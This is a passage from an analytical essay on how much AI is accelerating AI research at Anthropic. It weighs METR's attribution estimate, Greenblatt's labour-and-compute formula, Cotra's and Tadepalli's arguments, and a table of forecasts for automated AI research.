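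METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. This would be true if, for example, Anthropic's progress is now twice as fast as before but would have been 1.2 times as fast without AI. METR says this estimate is substantially uncertain. It thinks other factors mattered more when the acceleration began in late 2025, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration.

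Outsiders can't check the 80%. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says that Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the evidence could help other developers go faster. The evidence may not settle the matter anyway, since much of it, according to METR, had several plausible interpretations.

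The finding matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and if research automation is a plausible cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that the company's models had already crossed this early warning threshold in July, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold because of what it expects from future models, not what it has observed.

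The METR assessment partly supports the narrow reading. The agents are fixed models in scaffolds, and if METR is right, they contribute a great deal to real research. But people direct them, and nobody has published how much of the contribution comes from the scaffolds. The assessment fits the broad reading better, because the progress METR measured came from newly trained models.

### A model of labour and compute

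Premise 4 of the sufficiency claim is that nothing else, such as compute for experiments, holds research back. Greenblatt uses a simple formula to estimate how much compute matters:

$$R=L^{0.55}\times C^{0.45}$$

Here *L* is the serial labour acceleration, *C* is the factor by which compute for experiments has grown, and *R* is the resulting research speed-up. The exponents add up to 1, so if labour and compute both grow fourfold, research goes four times as fast. If only labour grows fourfold, research goes 4^0.55 ≈ 2.1 times as fast. Doubling compute as well multiplies this by 2^0.45 ≈ 1.37, for a total speed-up of about 2.9.

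The exponents are based on judgement. Greenblatt considers a labour exponent of 0.7 or 0.3 somewhat plausible, in which case four times as much labour would speed up research by a factor of 2.6 or 1.5, respectively.

Faster research doesn't speed up all of AI progress, because some of the progress comes from using more compute to train each model. If research on algorithms normally supplies two-thirds of progress and larger training runs supply one-third, the overall speed-up is

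$$P=\tfrac{2}{3}R+\tfrac{1}{3}$$

With *R* at about 2.1, overall progress is roughly 1.75 times as fast as normal. To reach twice the normal pace, *R* must rise to 2.5, which takes a labour acceleration of about 5.3. Greenblatt says the required acceleration would be about 8 under the forecasting model of the AI Futures Project, a research group. In spring 2026, Anthropic estimated that doubling progress would take about ten times the uplift it was then seeing. If that uplift was the fourfold figure from its survey, the required acceleration would be 40, and Greenblatt is very sceptical that it could be so high.

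Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's result. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. The argument has four steps:

1. If AI has roughly doubled overall progress while training compute grew at its usual rate, the improvement of algorithms must have sped up more than twofold, perhaps two- to threefold once we allow for uncertainty about AI's share.
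2. If labour and experiment compute are equally important, research speeds up by the square root of the labour acceleration. Labour must therefore have sped up by the square of two to three, or four- to ninefold.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more labour.
4. After several months at that pace, the acceleration needed today may be around tenfold.

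A tenfold acceleration would mean that Anthropic's researchers do ten days of thinking, reading and talking each day. Cotra notes that this figure agrees well with informal reports from Anthropic staff, who put their gain at about twelvefold. These reports are weaker support than they seem, because Greenblatt thought that the survey figure in spring was more than twice the true serial acceleration, and staff may still be overestimating. In his formula, a twelvefold acceleration would make overall progress nearly three times as fast, while METR measured about twice as fast. Cotra's third step or exaggerated reports could explain the difference.

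### How much of the credit belongs to compute

METR ruled out faster growth in the compute used for training, but experiments use compute too. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that this reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. If AI makes researchers *K* times as productive, they have more ideas worth testing, so the company has a strong incentive to increase its research compute by the same factor. Greenblatt's formula then gives

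$$R=K^{0.55}\times K^{0.45}=K$$

If research has doubled in speed, the additional labour contributes a factor of 2^0.55 ≈ 1.46 and the additional compute a factor of 2^0.45 ≈ 1.37. Going by the exponents, labour accounts for 55% of the speedup and compute for 45%. If we divide METR's 80% in the same way, AI's own share is 44%.

The argument shows only what Anthropic had reason to do, and the company may have acted differently. Chips are scarce, and Anthropic also needs them for training and for its customers. If each extra chip costs more than the last, the company would increase research compute by less than *K*, and more of the speedup would be due to AI.

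Tadepalli's argument requires research compute to have grown faster than before, and total spending doesn't show whether it did. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on chips and other infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. But this includes the cost of serving customers. Compute was also growing quickly before October 2025, and steady growth can't explain an acceleration. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI companies publish how they divide their compute. Such figures for 2024 onwards would help a lot in testing Tadepalli's argument.

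One could also credit AI with the speedup from the extra compute, because the company would have had less use for that compute otherwise. That is reasonable for explaining why progress sped up. It is less helpful for deciding whether AI labour is enough, because in this example a company with no extra chips would have sped up its research by a factor of 1.46, not 2.

### If labour and compute can't replace each other

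In Greenblatt's formula, more labour always helps, even if the company never buys another chip. This fits Aschenbrenner's argument that automated researchers would get more out of the same hardware. An extreme alternative is that labour and compute can't replace each other at all:

$$R=\min(L,C)$$

If every result takes a fixed amount of researchers' work and a fixed amount of compute, a laboratory that has just enough compute for its researchers gains nothing from making them faster until it gets more chips.

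A less extreme possibility is that researchers and experiments take turns. Suppose 55% of the time behind each result goes on human work and 45% on waiting for experiments. Then

$$R=\frac{1}{0.55/L+0.45/C}$$

Even infinitely fast researchers would speed this laboratory up only 2.2-fold, because the experiments would take as long as before.

| How labour and compute combine | 4 times the labour, same compute | 4 times the labour, twice the compute | 30 times the labour, same compute |
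|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's formula | 2.1 | 2.9 | 6.5 |
| Taking turns | 1.7 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| No replacement | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

With four times the labour and twice the compute, the first two formulas almost agree, so researchers couldn't distinguish them using data from a laboratory in that position. With 30 times the labour and the same compute, the formulas differ by a factor of three. Greenblatt relies on his formula only for increases of less than about thirtyfold. Full automation could bring far larger increases, and we can infer little about its effects from the speed-ups companies see now.

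The best evidence that labour can partly replace compute is the acceleration at Anthropic. Lorica reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, although Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. If research compute kept growing at its old rate while research sped up, the no-replacement formula must be wrong for a laboratory that started in balance. But if the growth of research compute sped up as much as Tadepalli suspects, the same acceleration fits all three formulas. The missing figures on research compute therefore matter for premise 4 as well as for the division of credit.

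OpenAI says compute is one factor limiting progress and expects that it may become more important as other bottlenecks shrink. The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026, but the company's compute had also grown, so we can't tell how much of the increase came from agents.

On 7 August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. Over the following week, the number of chips it assigned to Astra-class models for reinforcement learning fell by a further 59.2%. The number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the decline. Researchers evidently had other work waiting for those chips, which shows that compute was scarce. It doesn't show how much the displaced experiments were worth, so it doesn't favour the no-replacement formula over Greenblatt's.

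How far labour can replace compute probably depends on the type of research. An agent looking for a faster way to run a calculation can test its ideas on one chip in minutes. But an idea that helps only very large models needs very large experiments, however much thought goes into it beforehand. Premise 4 seems to hold well enough for the speed-ups seen so far, since Anthropic has kept accelerating. There is much less reason to think it would hold for laboratories with thousands of times more AI labour but only ordinary growth in chips.

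### Forecasts of automated research

Forecasters were recently too cautious, at least about Anthropic. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. But forecasts that look far apart are often about different milestones.

The AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, gives the most detailed account of the fast case. In March 2027, its fictional company runs 200,000 copies of a model that codes better than any person, but bottlenecks and diminishing returns mean that algorithms improve only four times as fast. The company also keeps its human engineers, partly because research taste has proved hard to train. AI surpasses the best human researchers that August. The scenario is one possible course of events, not the group's median forecast. Mowshowitz thinks the acceleration METR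 found is several months ahead of the scenario.

Mowshowitz also quotes Benjamin Todd, who extended the trend in Anthropic's internal data on automation. Cotra's naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within a year if the acceleration compounds. Neither extrapolation shows how likely the trend is to last. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) instead reports a panel's median forecasts, which are conditional on the milestone being reached this century.

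| Source | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, *AI 2027* | AI surpasses the best human AI researchers | August 2027 in the scenario |
| Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz | Claude leads Anthropic's internal research, then nearly full automation | Mid-2027, then the end of 2027 |
| Cotra | Superintelligence, if the acceleration compounds | Within a year of November 2026 |
| OpenAI | An automated AI researcher under human supervision | March 2028 (a target) |
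| Greenblatt, spring 2026 | AI that automates coding, then AI on a par with people at AI research and development | About 2030, then about 2031 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) |

None of these forecasts assumes that scaffolds around today's models are enough. In *AI 2027*, the company trains a series of new models in ever larger data centres, with growing help from earlier models. Cotra's and Todd's extrapolations also depend on each new model speeding up work on the next. OpenAI's target also requires further training, and the company says it will slow down or stop if it can't make its systems safe enough. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks in the summer of 2026. The panel's milestone doesn't specify a method, so any combination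 of scaffolds, training and compute would count.

The assumptions about compute differ more. Cotra's extrapolation holds only if AI labour keeps making up for research compute that grows no faster than before, and for ideas that become harder to find. If research mostly alternates between researchers' work and experiments, the acceleration would level off well before superintelligence unless the supply of chips also grew faster. *AI 2027* includes such limits, so its 200,000 copies achieve only a fourfold gain. OpenAI doesn't say how much compute its automated researcher will need.

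Greenblatt wrote that if he became convinced that the fourfold labour acceleration was real, he would expect automated coding in about 1.3 years instead of four, and parity at AI research and development in about 2.5 years instead of five. Those milestones would then fall in roughly 2027 and 2028. Cotra's tenfold estimate is well above fourfold, but it relies on METR's figure for how much of the acceleration AI caused, which Tadepalli disputes.

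The panel's dates are later partly because its milestone is much harder to reach. AI would have to outperform strong lawyers, accountants and managers as well as researchers, and success in many of these jobs can't be checked quickly. The panel also answered in April and May, before METR's assessment. A company could automate its own research in 2028 without proving the panel wrong. But if the automated researchers sped up progress as much as Cotra's extrapolation implies, the broader milestone would arrive long before the 2040s.
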